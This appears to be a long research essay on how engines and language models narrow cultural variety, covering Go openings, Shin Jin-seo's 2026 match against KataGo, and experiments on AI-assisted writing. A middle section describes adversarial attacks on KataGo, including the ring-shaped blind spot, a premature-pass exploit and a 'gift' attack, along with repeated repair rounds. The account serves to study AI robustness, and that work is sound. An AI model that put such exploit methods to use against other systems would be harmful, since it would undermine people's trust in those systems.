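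Experimental evidence supports the idea that too much contact can make a group settle early. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked groups of six people to improve a virtual remedy by combining three ingredients at a time. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate lines of development, and the final stages required the third new ingredient from both lines. In fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each of the 72 trials. Partly connected groups were split into three pairs, with occasional visits between pairs in the second half.

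None of the fully connected groups found both third-level ingredients, but 58.3% of the partly connected groups did. Players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so fully connected groups quickly committed to one line of remedies. They were ahead early on, but found no better remedies after an average of only 35 trials.

Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, explored the same idea with a simulated population of 600. To improve an item of complexity C, a simulated person must already know at least

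Cʳ

different items, where r sets how much invention depends on variety. When r = 1, following a single line of development always provides enough items, and one fully connected population does best. When r = 1.6, improving an item of complexity 3 requires six items (3^1.6 ≈ 5.8), but a single line provides only three. People then need ideas from other lines, and ten groups of 60 reach the highest complexity. Sixty groups of ten do badly in both cases, because learners make mistakes and too few people know each idea to keep it alive. If people move between groups too often, everyone learns the same things and the advantage of separation shrinks.

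Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many apparently different ways of improving a group's decisions work by keeping alternatives in circulation for longer, which leads to better solutions but delays agreement. They assume that people share information willingly and agree on how good each solution is. Go professionals fit these assumptions only partly, because they compete for prize money and, before engines, had no reliable way to settle whether an opening was good.

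It is also unclear whether Go resembles the remedy experiment closely enough. A player can put the first stone anywhere, so an abandoned opening is always available. Derex and Boyd mention an earlier experiment in which participants could jump to any point on a map and better-connected groups did better. But an opening is of limited use without knowledge of its continuations, which players build up over years. Q16,D4 disappeared in Japan before 1868 and returned only in the late 20th century, with new continuations. This suggests that players can recover a lost opening, but it may take a very long time.

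Beheim's figures also show only that openings disappeared, and some of them may have been weak. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes a general tendency for populations to concentrate on refining what already works well, which would reduce variety without anyone making a mistake. Researchers could have a modern engine evaluate the openings that vanished between the early 1980s and 2012, using the komi of the time. If these score about as well as those that survived, that would suggest that a more connected population dropped good ideas too early.

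### First moves and corner patterns

Beheim's findings need not conflict with the sharp narrowing of corner patterns after 2017, because the two studies measure different parts of the opening. The first two moves usually claim two different corners. A joseki starts later, when a player enters a corner the opponent has already occupied, so the two measures hardly overlap.

Shannon diversity makes it easy to see how both results can be true. The diversity of whole openings is a product:

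D(whole opening) = D(first two moves) × D(continuations)

where the last term is an average over the different starting pairs. Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that the diversity of first moves rises from 6 to 8 while the diversity of continuations falls from 200 to 20. The first two moves have become a third more varied, but the diversity of whole openings has dropped from 1,200 to 160.

Beheim found some evidence of such narrowing in the first seven moves. After Q16,D16, the number of common continuations grew enormously between 1992 and 2015, then shrank in the engine era. After Q16,D4, it stayed about the same. This evidence is weaker than the corner data because the earlier period lasted 24 years and the later one only nine, and more fashions can come and go in a longer period.

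Professionals also seem to imitate engines most in the part of the game where the corner patterns occur. *PGD* reports that after 2016, professionals' choices matched an engine's much more often in the first 50 moves, while agreement later in the game grew far less.

The timing of the two changes suggests different causes. The concentration of corner patterns was stable from 2003 until 2017, even though the variety of first moves fell to its lowest point in 2012. If larger, better-connected communities were enough to narrow corner play, it should have shown some narrowing in those years. Player networks are therefore a plausible explanation for the earlier decline in first moves, but a poor one for the sudden change in the corners, which engines explain better. The networks probably helped the engines' ideas spread quickly.

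### Separating engines from the internet

Choi and colleagues could extend their corner index back to the 1980s to see what happened when players first went online. Any narrowing in the 1990s would show how much the internet can narrow corner play without strong engines. If corner play stayed varied throughout that decade, the internet alone would seem a much less likely cause of the narrowing after 2017.

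Another approach would be to measure variety within each community separately from differences between communities. Suppose three countries each use five openings of their own, equally often, for a total of 15. If the internet brings the players together and they all settle on the same eight openings, the total falls to eight, but variety within each country rises from five to eight. If the players instead study with engines and all adopt the same three openings, variety falls both within each country and overall.

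Real data would be messier, since better-connected players might also settle on three. The most informative cases would be communities that rarely played one another. If they took up the same previously rare corner pattern at about the same time, engines would be a natural explanation, especially if the pattern was also an engine's top choice. If a pattern moved gradually from one community to the next through players who had met, human contact would probably matter more. GoGoD records names and dates, and Beheim has built the network of matches, so most of the necessary data exist. The main gap is data on which games people watched online, since a professional can copy a move from a stranger's game as easily as from an engine.

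### Rediscovered openings

The first version of AlphaGo was trained partly on human games, so its agreement with human players meant little. AlphaGo Zero and later engines learned without them. Beheim treats these later engines as a natural experiment on whether human openings were accidents of history. The engines seem to have rediscovered much of human opening play while improving on parts of it, as AlphaZero did in chess. If human openings were accidents, an engine that had never seen a human game would probably play completely differently.

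Beheim remarks that AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to players in 1916 but not necessarily to players in 2016. This implies that humans had moved toward strong openings on their own over that century, and it suggests that their long convergence came at least partly from discovering better play.

But the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Beheim excluded engines' games from the database, so the study shows that people kept the same families of openings after they began studying with engines, but not how closely the engines' own openings match them. A direct comparison would measure the divergence between the first moves of an engine trained without human games and those of professionals in, say, 2012.

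If engines rate many early moves almost equally, as tuesdaybornwhale says, the discovery of good moves also can't fully explain why so few openings survive. It would explain why players dropped the bad moves, but their preference for a few of the good ones may still be a matter of fashion.

Agreement between an engine and human players is also informative only if they reached their conclusions separately, as AlphaGo Zero and the professionals of 2012 did. When professionals who study with engines now choose the same move as an engine, their agreement adds little evidence that the move is good.

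Engine play contradicted much of what professionals believed about the corners. Before 2017, corner play was far more varied than it was afterwards, yet nearly all professionals held the same mistaken view of the early 3-3 invasion.

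## What engine-trained Go experts can see in the engine's play

Engines showed professionals that they had been wrong about the early 3-3 invasion, and most strong players have now learned from engines. If an engine is wrong, people may have to correct it, which requires recognising a bad move even when the engine recommends it.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in a Seoul television studio. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes the match as an attempt to show that people can learn to play better with AI's help. Shin was an obvious choice because he is the top-ranked player and uses engines heavily.

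Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). He won the second on 19 July by 4.5 points and the third on 21 July by 11.5. According to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, the second game made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though he had a handicap.

Shin placed two black stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo got half a point of komi instead of the usual 7.5 or so. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher and streamer whom Lantz interviewed about the match, values this head start at about 18 to 18.5 points.

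At the start of the third game, Shin's win rate was 99%, according to the Korean news agency Yonhap. That figure is misleading for a game between a human and an engine, because KataGo learned to estimate win rates from games it played against itself. Professionals usually lose to FineArt with the same handicap, and Yonhap reported that people in the Go world thought winning even one game would be a good result for Shin.

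The conditions also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo also played without its handicap mode. Its developers trained that mode by matching a copy of KataGo that searched a lot against one that searched much less, so that the stronger copy learned which aggressive moves a weaker opponent would struggle to answer. Morse thinks KataGo could have won the second game with it on. The sponsors want to hold a match every year and may use stronger settings next time.

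KataGo began the first game with a very unusual approach to a corner. Shin concluded that the engine was trying to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. By Morse's account, Shin then defended too much, started a fight in the centre to make up for it, and lost. Morse also assumed from the strange move that handicap mode was on, but it was off. KataGo should almost never play such a move with the mode off, and Morse can't explain why it did. Both men knew KataGo well enough to spot the odd move immediately, but that didn't help them work out the reason for it.

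### Using KataGo's own joseki against it

In the second game Shin chose a long joseki known as the flying dagger. It fills a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Professionals still make mistakes in this joseki after years of study, but Morse says Shin played it perfectly because he had memorised the answers from KataGo. Morse adds that KataGo has no information about what its opponent may have memorised, so it had no reason to avoid the line.

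Shin's accuracy in that corner came from the engine, so it is poor evidence that he can judge the engine's moves. If KataGo's analysis of the joseki had contained a subtle mistake, he would probably have memorised the mistake too. But choosing to play the joseki was his own judgement. He was far ahead, so he wanted a simpler game, and he knew he could rely on his memory for this sequence. A list of candidate moves with win rates doesn't account for either of these reasons.

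Shin needed more than memorised moves to win the game. He told 羊城晚报 that his opening plan had worked, but that the pressure grew in the middlegame and he briefly thought he would lose. He found the right moves in a complicated fight and kept part of his lead. According to Morse, no human had previously survived a fight like that against KataGo.

In the third game Shin mostly avoided fights and concentrated on secure territory. He started about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so his moves lost about 7 points over roughly 110 moves, or 0.06 points per move. In the second game his moves lost about 14 points. Morse thinks many of the losses in the third game were small amounts that Shin gave up deliberately to simplify the position. A player can do that only with a comfortable lead, and Morse doesn't believe Shin could hold KataGo to a close game on even terms.

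### Reading and judgement

Go players use "reading" to mean working out a sequence move by move, and "judgement" to mean deciding who is ahead in the resulting position. Morse thinks Shin read better than KataGo in all three games, though elsewhere in the interview he calls their reading roughly equal. KataGo was far better at judgement. For example, Shin might read out two sequences, one that leaves him ahead by seven points and another by eight, and be unable to tell which is which.

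This is one commentator's impression, and the time limits could explain part of it. Shin could spend many minutes on a fight that KataGo had to resolve in 20 seconds. A fairer test would give both the same amount of time, on fights with a provable answer and on quiet positions that a much longer search had already scored.

If Morse is right, a top professional could check some of an engine's recommendations but not others. When KataGo's move depends on capturing a group, Shin can read the sequence and see whether the capture works. But he mostly has to trust the engine when it rates one safe move half a point above another.

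Shin sometimes disagrees with the engine. Morse recalls commentaries on his own championship games in which Shin called KataGo's recommendation an error and gave a different move as correct. Morse says that finding mistakes in KataGo's analysis isn't especially hard for someone who knows what they are doing, but he doesn't say how often Shin turned out to be right. Someone could collect these disagreements and run KataGo on each position for several hours. If it then recommended Shin's move in most of them, that would be good evidence that he can spot errors in its initial recommendations. The test would miss any error that KataGo continues to make however long it searches.

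The errors Morse describes are small, typically worth about a point over a game. He thinks even a perfect player would beat KataGo by no more than the value of one stone, about 14 points, because games between top engines are extremely close. But close games show only that the engines are about equally strong. If they all misjudge the same kind of position, none of them will steer the game toward it, and the results will be just as close. Researchers had already found a weakness of this kind.

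### The ring-shaped blind spot

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained purely to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, learned only from its own side of the games, and could predict KataGo's replies by running its network.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers blocked this method and trained a new attacker, which found a much more serious flaw.

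The new attacker lets KataGo form a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network evaluates the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere until the attacker can capture the whole group. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above human level. At ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. That much search takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so a longer search isn't a practical defence.

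The attacker is otherwise a terrible Go player. It loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A ranking by overall strength can't reveal a weakness like KataGo's.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack by hand. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online Go server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat any opponent virtually every time. Other people then used the method against FineArt, Leela Zero and two more engines.

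In an interview with Go Magic, KataGo's creator, David Wu, partly explains the mistake. An eye is an empty point inside a group, and an opponent can't capture a group that has two real ones. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The rule fails for groups that loop back on themselves, which are rare in the engine's training games. Wu thinks the network applies methods that work for ordinary groups to these shapes, but says nobody is completely sure why the mistake occurs.

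### Why experts had not found it

KataGo had been available since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the flaw before they did. Experts had therefore used the engine for years without discovering the flaw, or at least without making it public.

People who had learned from engines could still judge a ring correctly once they saw one, even though the engine misjudged it. Pelrine, whose analysis appears on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says a human would easily see the trap and avoid it. When the team put the attacker on a public server for a month, novice players beat it.

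The likelier reason is that they had almost never looked at one. A player who studies with KataGo usually reviews games between competent people and follows the engine's suggestions, and neither leads to these positions. Setting the trap means playing badly for dozens of moves against an opponent who appears to be winning easily. Professionals also had little reason to try, because they were using KataGo to improve their own play, not to find the engine's weaknesses. Many expert users can therefore miss a serious flaw if they all use a system in the same normal way.

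Understanding the flaw was much easier than finding it. The search for the ring attack used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, whereas Pelrine needed only game records to understand it. Wu says that people usually grasp the idea after a few examples, although looped groups can fool them at first.

But the ring may be an unusually easy case. Morse points out that it became famous because people could understand it, and suspects that KataGo also misjudges kinds of position that have no simple description. An expert shown one of those might see KataGo lose without learning anything general about when to distrust it.

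Researchers could test whether heavy engine study makes people slower to notice such errors. They could show players positions that KataGo confidently misjudges, with its evaluation beside them, and compare those who learned mainly from engines with those who learned mainly from human teachers. The players would have to be unaware of the flaw, and the ring flaw is now well known, so researchers would probably need a less famous one.

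### How well the repairs have worked

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped working and won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. After further training, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of 400 games against that version.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested more thorough repairs. They attacked newer versions of KataGo and ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the engine then trained against it. They also built a strong engine around a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly. KataGo's network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings.

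| Engine | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | New ring | 512 | 81% |
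| After nine rounds of repair | Ring from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't form a simple trend, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the engines did different amounts of search. Some repairs also helped more than the table shows. The new ring attack that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the engine searched 4,096 positions per move. But every repaired engine still lost a large share of games to some newly trained attacker.

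In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This weakness was new and unrelated to rings. The attack became less effective as KataGo searched more.

The vision transformer result suggests that the type of network wasn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. An engine that only plays an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way may gain little from exploring strange positions.

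People seem to learn the idea of the ring in a way the networks do not. Tseng and colleagues found that the variants look only subtly different to people and are about equally easy for them to defend against. They also found that an engine that has learned to handle one variant may fail against the next. A human expert could also carry out several of the newer attacks by hand.

Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Morse says the well-known attack no longer works and played no part in Shin's victory. These statements are consistent with the 2024 results, because training on known examples protects an engine from known attacks but may leave it open to a new one.

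### Students who consulted engines

In the ring positions, people judged better than the engine once they looked at the board for themselves. In a 2026 essay, a Go teacher who rejects the claim that professionals have improved also describes amateurs who often stopped looking for themselves. The teacher began reviewing games for an online school in 2020. The school's practice league had no ratings or prizes, so the staff hadn't expected much cheating. The teacher now estimates that about half the students used an engine in at least one game and that one in ten used one constantly.

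Some students confessed to cheating, and the teacher interviewed many of them. They usually hadn't planned to. They would get stuck on a difficult move, glance at a second screen where the engine was already running, and play the move it showed. Others wanted to avoid looking incompetent, and some allowed themselves only moves that lost no more than a certain number of points.

The students' descriptions of these games shocked the teacher. They felt that they had kept artistic control and that the engine had merely helped them bring out abilities they already had. This was partly true for the students with a points limit, because they chose among the moves within the limit. But the engine had already removed every serious mistake, so they couldn't find out how good their choices would have been without it. The teacher compares them to mathematics students who can follow each step of a proof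 but discover in the exam that they can't produce one.

Reviewers who suspect cheating usually check the game with their own engine. In the essay, the teacher says that after seeing its analysis, they come to think of the engine's move as natural, decide that a human could easily have found it, and so underestimate how often players cheat. One commenter on the essay made the related point that a move can feel obvious after the engine has shown it, even if the player is no better at finding it.

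All of this is anecdote, and the teacher presents it that way. The estimates depend on the teacher's own ability to spot engine use, and the students who agreed to talk may not be typical. Reviewers may also be cautious for a better reason, since a false accusation can do a lot of harm. To separate these explanations, researchers could take games in which they know who used an engine, give half the reviewers an engine and the other half only the moves, and ask both groups to identify the cheats. If the teacher is right, the reviewers with an engine would call more of the cheats' moves natural, though they might still catch more cheats by counting how many moves matched the engine's.

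Several commenters disagreed with the teacher's interpretation. Some argued that Go players have always borrowed from stronger authorities, and that amateurs copied professionals' openings without understanding them long before AlphaGo. Another thought cheating was wrong mainly because it deceives an opponent who wanted to play a person, whatever it does to the cheater's own thinking. Another asked what handing a culture over to AI means and why it would be bad, which the essay mostly takes for granted.

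The objection about copying is a good one, but engines differ from the old authorities because they can supply moves for the whole game. A student in 2010 who copied a professional's opening still had to play the rest of the game alone, and would soon learn how much they had understood. A student who has the engine open throughout the game doesn't get that test of their understanding.

Other commenters described more active ways of using engines. One had played chess with Stockfish's help, with permission, and kept trying moves other than its recommendation to see why they were worse. Morse predicts how a change would affect the score before checking it with KataGo. If he expects a gain of half a point and KataGo shows a loss of three, he knows he has misunderstood something and tries to work out what. He warns that players who look at the engine's answer first never form a question of their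 own. Neither he nor the teacher has measured whether predicting first makes players better at catching an engine's mistakes.

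## Experiments on writing with language models

When Go and chess players converge, they can usually cite an engine's win rate as evidence that they are converging on better moves. Writers have no comparable measure, because no program can score how close an essay on money and happiness comes to the truth. If many people use the same language model and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is little evidence that the conclusion is right. Convergence may do no harm in parts of writing that have fairly clear standards, such as spelling and whether each paragraph follows from the last, but it is harder to justify in opinions, arguments and examples.

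### Why models give similar answers

A language model builds its text piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it learned in training. It can therefore answer the same question differently each time, but everyone who asks draws on the same probabilities. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* explains that most answers then come from the region where the probabilities are highest, which raises the quality of each answer and shrinks the differences between them. In one of the experiments it describes, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. The ideas of people working without AI were all unique, but 94% of the ChatGPT-assisted ideas shared overlapping concepts, and nine people named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". They hadn't copied one another, because ChatGPT users converged even when working independently, according to Knowledge at Wharton's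 *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*

Switching to another company's model may not add much variety. According to The Decoder, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found that individual models repeat themselves and that models from different companies produce the same ideas, sometimes in identical phrases. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 chatbots and 102 people the same tests of verbal creativity. The chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's, according to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026). When Wenger and Kenett turned up the randomness to get more variety, the chatbots produced nonsense.

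One likely reason is that companies train their models on overlapping text from the internet. Some also train new models on text that existing models wrote, which can pass on a lack of variety. A third possible reason is that developers train models to give answers that human raters prefer, which will favour typical answers if raters like familiar ones. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that human-preference evaluators favoured common arguments over rare ones.

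In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested how much each stage of training contributes to the similarity of a model's answers. They took four models whose developers had released a version from every stage after the initial training on raw text, and collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good responses, the answers to most questions already scored above 0.7. The next stage, training on ranked answers, raised the scores only modestly, so human ratings can't be the main source of sameness in these models. The 100 questions were already known to produce similar answers, so the scores probably overstate the sameness of answers to ordinary questions.

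The researchers then tested three base models, which have had only the initial training. When asked to complete a metaphor about time, the models gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same request, one model called time a river in 87% of 100 attempts, and the other two called it a thief in 85% and 76%. If one metaphor makes up 87% of answers, the effective number (1/HHI) can't be higher than about 1.3. All three models also settled on a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language.

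Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reveals and strengthens preferences from the initial training but doesn't introduce new ones. When they included a single example comparing time to a sandwich among roughly a thousand training examples, the tuned model still preferred to compare time to a river. But five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it to the model, so the claim that tuning doesn't introduce new preferences is too strong. The study also covers metaphors on only five topics. Still, it suggests that developers can't restore variety just by changing how they use human ratings.

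### People writing with and without help

Similar output from language models affects human thought only if people accept it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from experiments that compare people who wrote with a model's help with people who wrote without it.

In 2023, Padmakumar and He ran one of the first experiments on writing with language models. People wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) reports that the essays written with InstructGPT were more similar across authors and less varied in words and content.

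*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found a similar loss of variety in fiction. Participants wrote eight-sentence stories, and some could first see story ideas from a language model. Evaluators thought the stories by people with AI ideas were better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But these stories were also more alike. Among writers who saw one AI idea, similarity rose by 0.56 standard deviations, which put a typical story at about the 71st percentile for similarity in the unassisted group.

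A person using an AI assistant may not notice any loss of variety. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts for creative work. Each ChatGPT user's ideas were about as varied as each card user's, but different ChatGPT users had more similar ideas to one another because ChatGPT had suggested similar things to them.

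The average homogenizing effect across such studies is small. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of ideas, designs and creative writing. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport.

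In most of these experiments, participants never see each other's texts, so the results may differ when people and models build on each other's work. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes networks in which each participant rewrote a neighbour's story. Stories from AI-only networks were more varied at first, but those from mixed networks of people and AI later became more varied, apparently because people preserved parts of the stories that the AI agents discarded.

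The kind of help also matters. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) tested AI help at different stages of writing metaphors. The loss of variety was concentrated where AI supplied the ideas. If people came up with the ideas themselves, a linguistically diverse group kept its advantage in variety even with AI assistance. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI suggestion moved closer to it in wording, structure and sentiment, and a complete answer had a stronger effect than an outline. Their meaning also tended to move closer, but not consistently enough to be statistically significant. (*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares one general assistant with a pair of specialised ones.)

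### Effects on opinions

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) looked at the positions people took. The researchers asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 people access to GPT-4o-mini and told the other 45 not to use a language model. Of the 55, 28 used it for less than 40% of their text, including 12 who refused to use it at all. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

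Heavy users were 68.9% more likely than the control group to write an essay that took neither side. They also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied as the control group.

The 68.9% increase is relative, so it sounds larger than it is. If 30% of the control essays had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would have been about 51%, a difference of five or six people. The more serious problem is that participants chose how much to use the model, since the researchers randomised only access to it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays anyway.

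Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If the light users took sides as often as the control group, neutral essays would be about 34% more common in the group with access. That difference might not be statistically significant in a trial this small. So the trial is some evidence that assistants make people's stated opinions more neutral, but a larger one would have to confirm it.

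Abdulhai and colleagues also found that the light users' essays resembled the control group's, and they suggest that using a model only to look things up avoids homogenization. That may be true, but 12 of the 28 light users never used the model, so some resemblance was inevitable. A better trial would randomly assign people to different uses, such as looking up facts, getting criticism, or generating a first draft.

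### Models editing human drafts

People who let a model write most of an essay may not care much about it. A more careful writer might finish a draft and ask only for edits. Abdulhai and colleagues studied this kind of editing using 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

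The students made small changes in many different directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when the instructions asked for minimal edits. The change in vocabulary between each draft and its revision, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, was around 0.2 to 0.3 for the students and averaged 0.476 for Claude Haiku, which distorted the meaning least of the three models. All three models also cut the number of pronouns by 40–60%, which made the essays less personal.

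Some edits changed the argument. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the sentence no longer made sense. All three models were among their companies' smaller ones, so stronger models might follow such instructions better.

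Essays can all shift in the same direction without becoming more alike, because if each moves the same distance, they stay as far apart as before. Most of the study's measures show how far each essay moved from its draft, so they are better evidence that the essays lost meaning than that they became more alike.

Inoshita and colleagues measured variety more directly. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays on two topics, car-free cities and the American electoral college, under three different instructions. It also wrote 1,375 essays from scratch, which brought the total to 6,875, including the originals. GPT-5 then scored every essay on six features of its structure. No students took part in the rewriting, so the study shows what happens when students accept every change a model makes.

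The rewritten essays were better, but they varied less in cohesion, or how their parts fitted together. The variance in cohesion fell by 70–78%, so the standard deviation roughly halved. This may be a good thing, since badly connected essays are hard to read. The variance would also have to fall if most rewritten essays scored near the top of the scale. By contrast, the number of perspectives in each essay varied more after rewriting.

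More specific instructions also turned a loss of variety in depth of argument into a gain. One of them asked the model to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments, which could have changed this score almost by definition. The result still shows that the same model can reduce or increase variety in writing depending on the request, although students in a hurry may be more likely to type "Please improve this essay".

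*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues. In its experiments, rewriting by language models reduced differences in style but preserved meaning. The two studies may judge meaning by different standards. An edit can reverse an essay's conclusion while keeping its subject and most of its content, and a general measure of meaning could easily miss the reversal. Researchers could find out how often this happens by asking the original writers whether they still agree with the edited versions.

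### Model-written essays and public debate

Kim and colleagues compared essays written entirely by models with essays written by people, and did not study people writing with a model's help. The human essays came from two American publications that invited several contributors to answer the same question. There were 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. Five models from different companies answered the same questions under varied instructions, producing 23,381 essays.

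The researchers had another model extract each essay's main argument and decide whether any two arguments on the same question substantially overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with each of two human judges 93% of the time. An argument is unique if it overlaps with no other in its group. Because larger groups offer more chances for overlap, the researchers calculated the probability that an argument would be unique in a random sample of m. If the group has n arguments and d of the others overlap with this one, the probability is

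C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose nine people answer a question and one other person makes the same argument as you. In a sample of five, your argument has a 50% chance of being unique (35/70).

| Measure | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
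| Unique supporting arguments, given the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Strong position for or against | 76.1% | 63.4% |
| Neutral or noncommittal | 7.2% | 9.4% |

On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene while giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers did. The other writers discussed topics such as the meaning of religious purification and the futility of trying to control life's messiness.

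The gap between 65.3% and 3.4% exaggerates the difference between people and models in two ways. First, editors who invite people to a debate usually want them to disagree, so ordinary people answering the same questions would probably repeat one another more. Second, the researchers sampled each model several times but used only one representative argument from each, so the 3.4% shows that different companies' models have nearly the same typical answer, but not how varied all their answers are.

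When Kim and colleagues asked the models for a diverse set of essays, the share of unique arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. But a typical model covered only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made, and many of its new arguments matched nothing in the human essays. Together, the five models found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. A writer who asks for diverse ideas will therefore get more variety, but may still miss unusual arguments that would come from a particular person's experience.

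In another test, closer to assisted writing, the researchers gave a model a human contributor's main argument, tone and a short biography, and asked for an essay from that person's point of view. This only partly restored the variety of supporting arguments. Writers who bring their own opinion to a model may therefore still defend it with the same reasons as everyone else.

The models' essays were neutral only slightly more often than the human ones, a much smaller difference than in the trial on money and happiness. The tendency toward neutral positions may depend heavily on the model and the question.

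### Similarity scores and text length

Kim and colleagues compared arguments directly, but most studies of homogenization use a quicker method. A program called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is supposed to represent its meaning. For two embeddings A and B, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(A, B) = A · B / (|A| |B|)

Researchers calculate the similarity of every pair of texts in a group and take the average. A higher average is supposed to mean that people are saying more similar things.

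Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show that the average cosine similarity between text embeddings can be a badly misleading measure of homogenization. If all the embeddings are vectors of length 1, the average similarity of a large group is almost exactly the squared length of the group's mean embedding. Any feature the texts share that moves their embeddings in the same direction therefore raises the average, even if it has nothing to do with meaning. With some encoders, the embeddings of longer texts all lie closer to one shared direction, so text length alone can make a group look more homogeneous.

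To demonstrate this, Liu and Shu took 20,000 long Reddit comments and cut them to different lengths. The authors and topics stayed the same, but the average similarity changed:

| Encoder | First 10 words | First 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| mpnet | between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length | no steady trend |

DeBERTa also did worst on random pairs of comments, giving them an average similarity of 0.924, which leaves little room to detect real convergence. Unlike BGE and mpnet, it was not trained to compare sentences.

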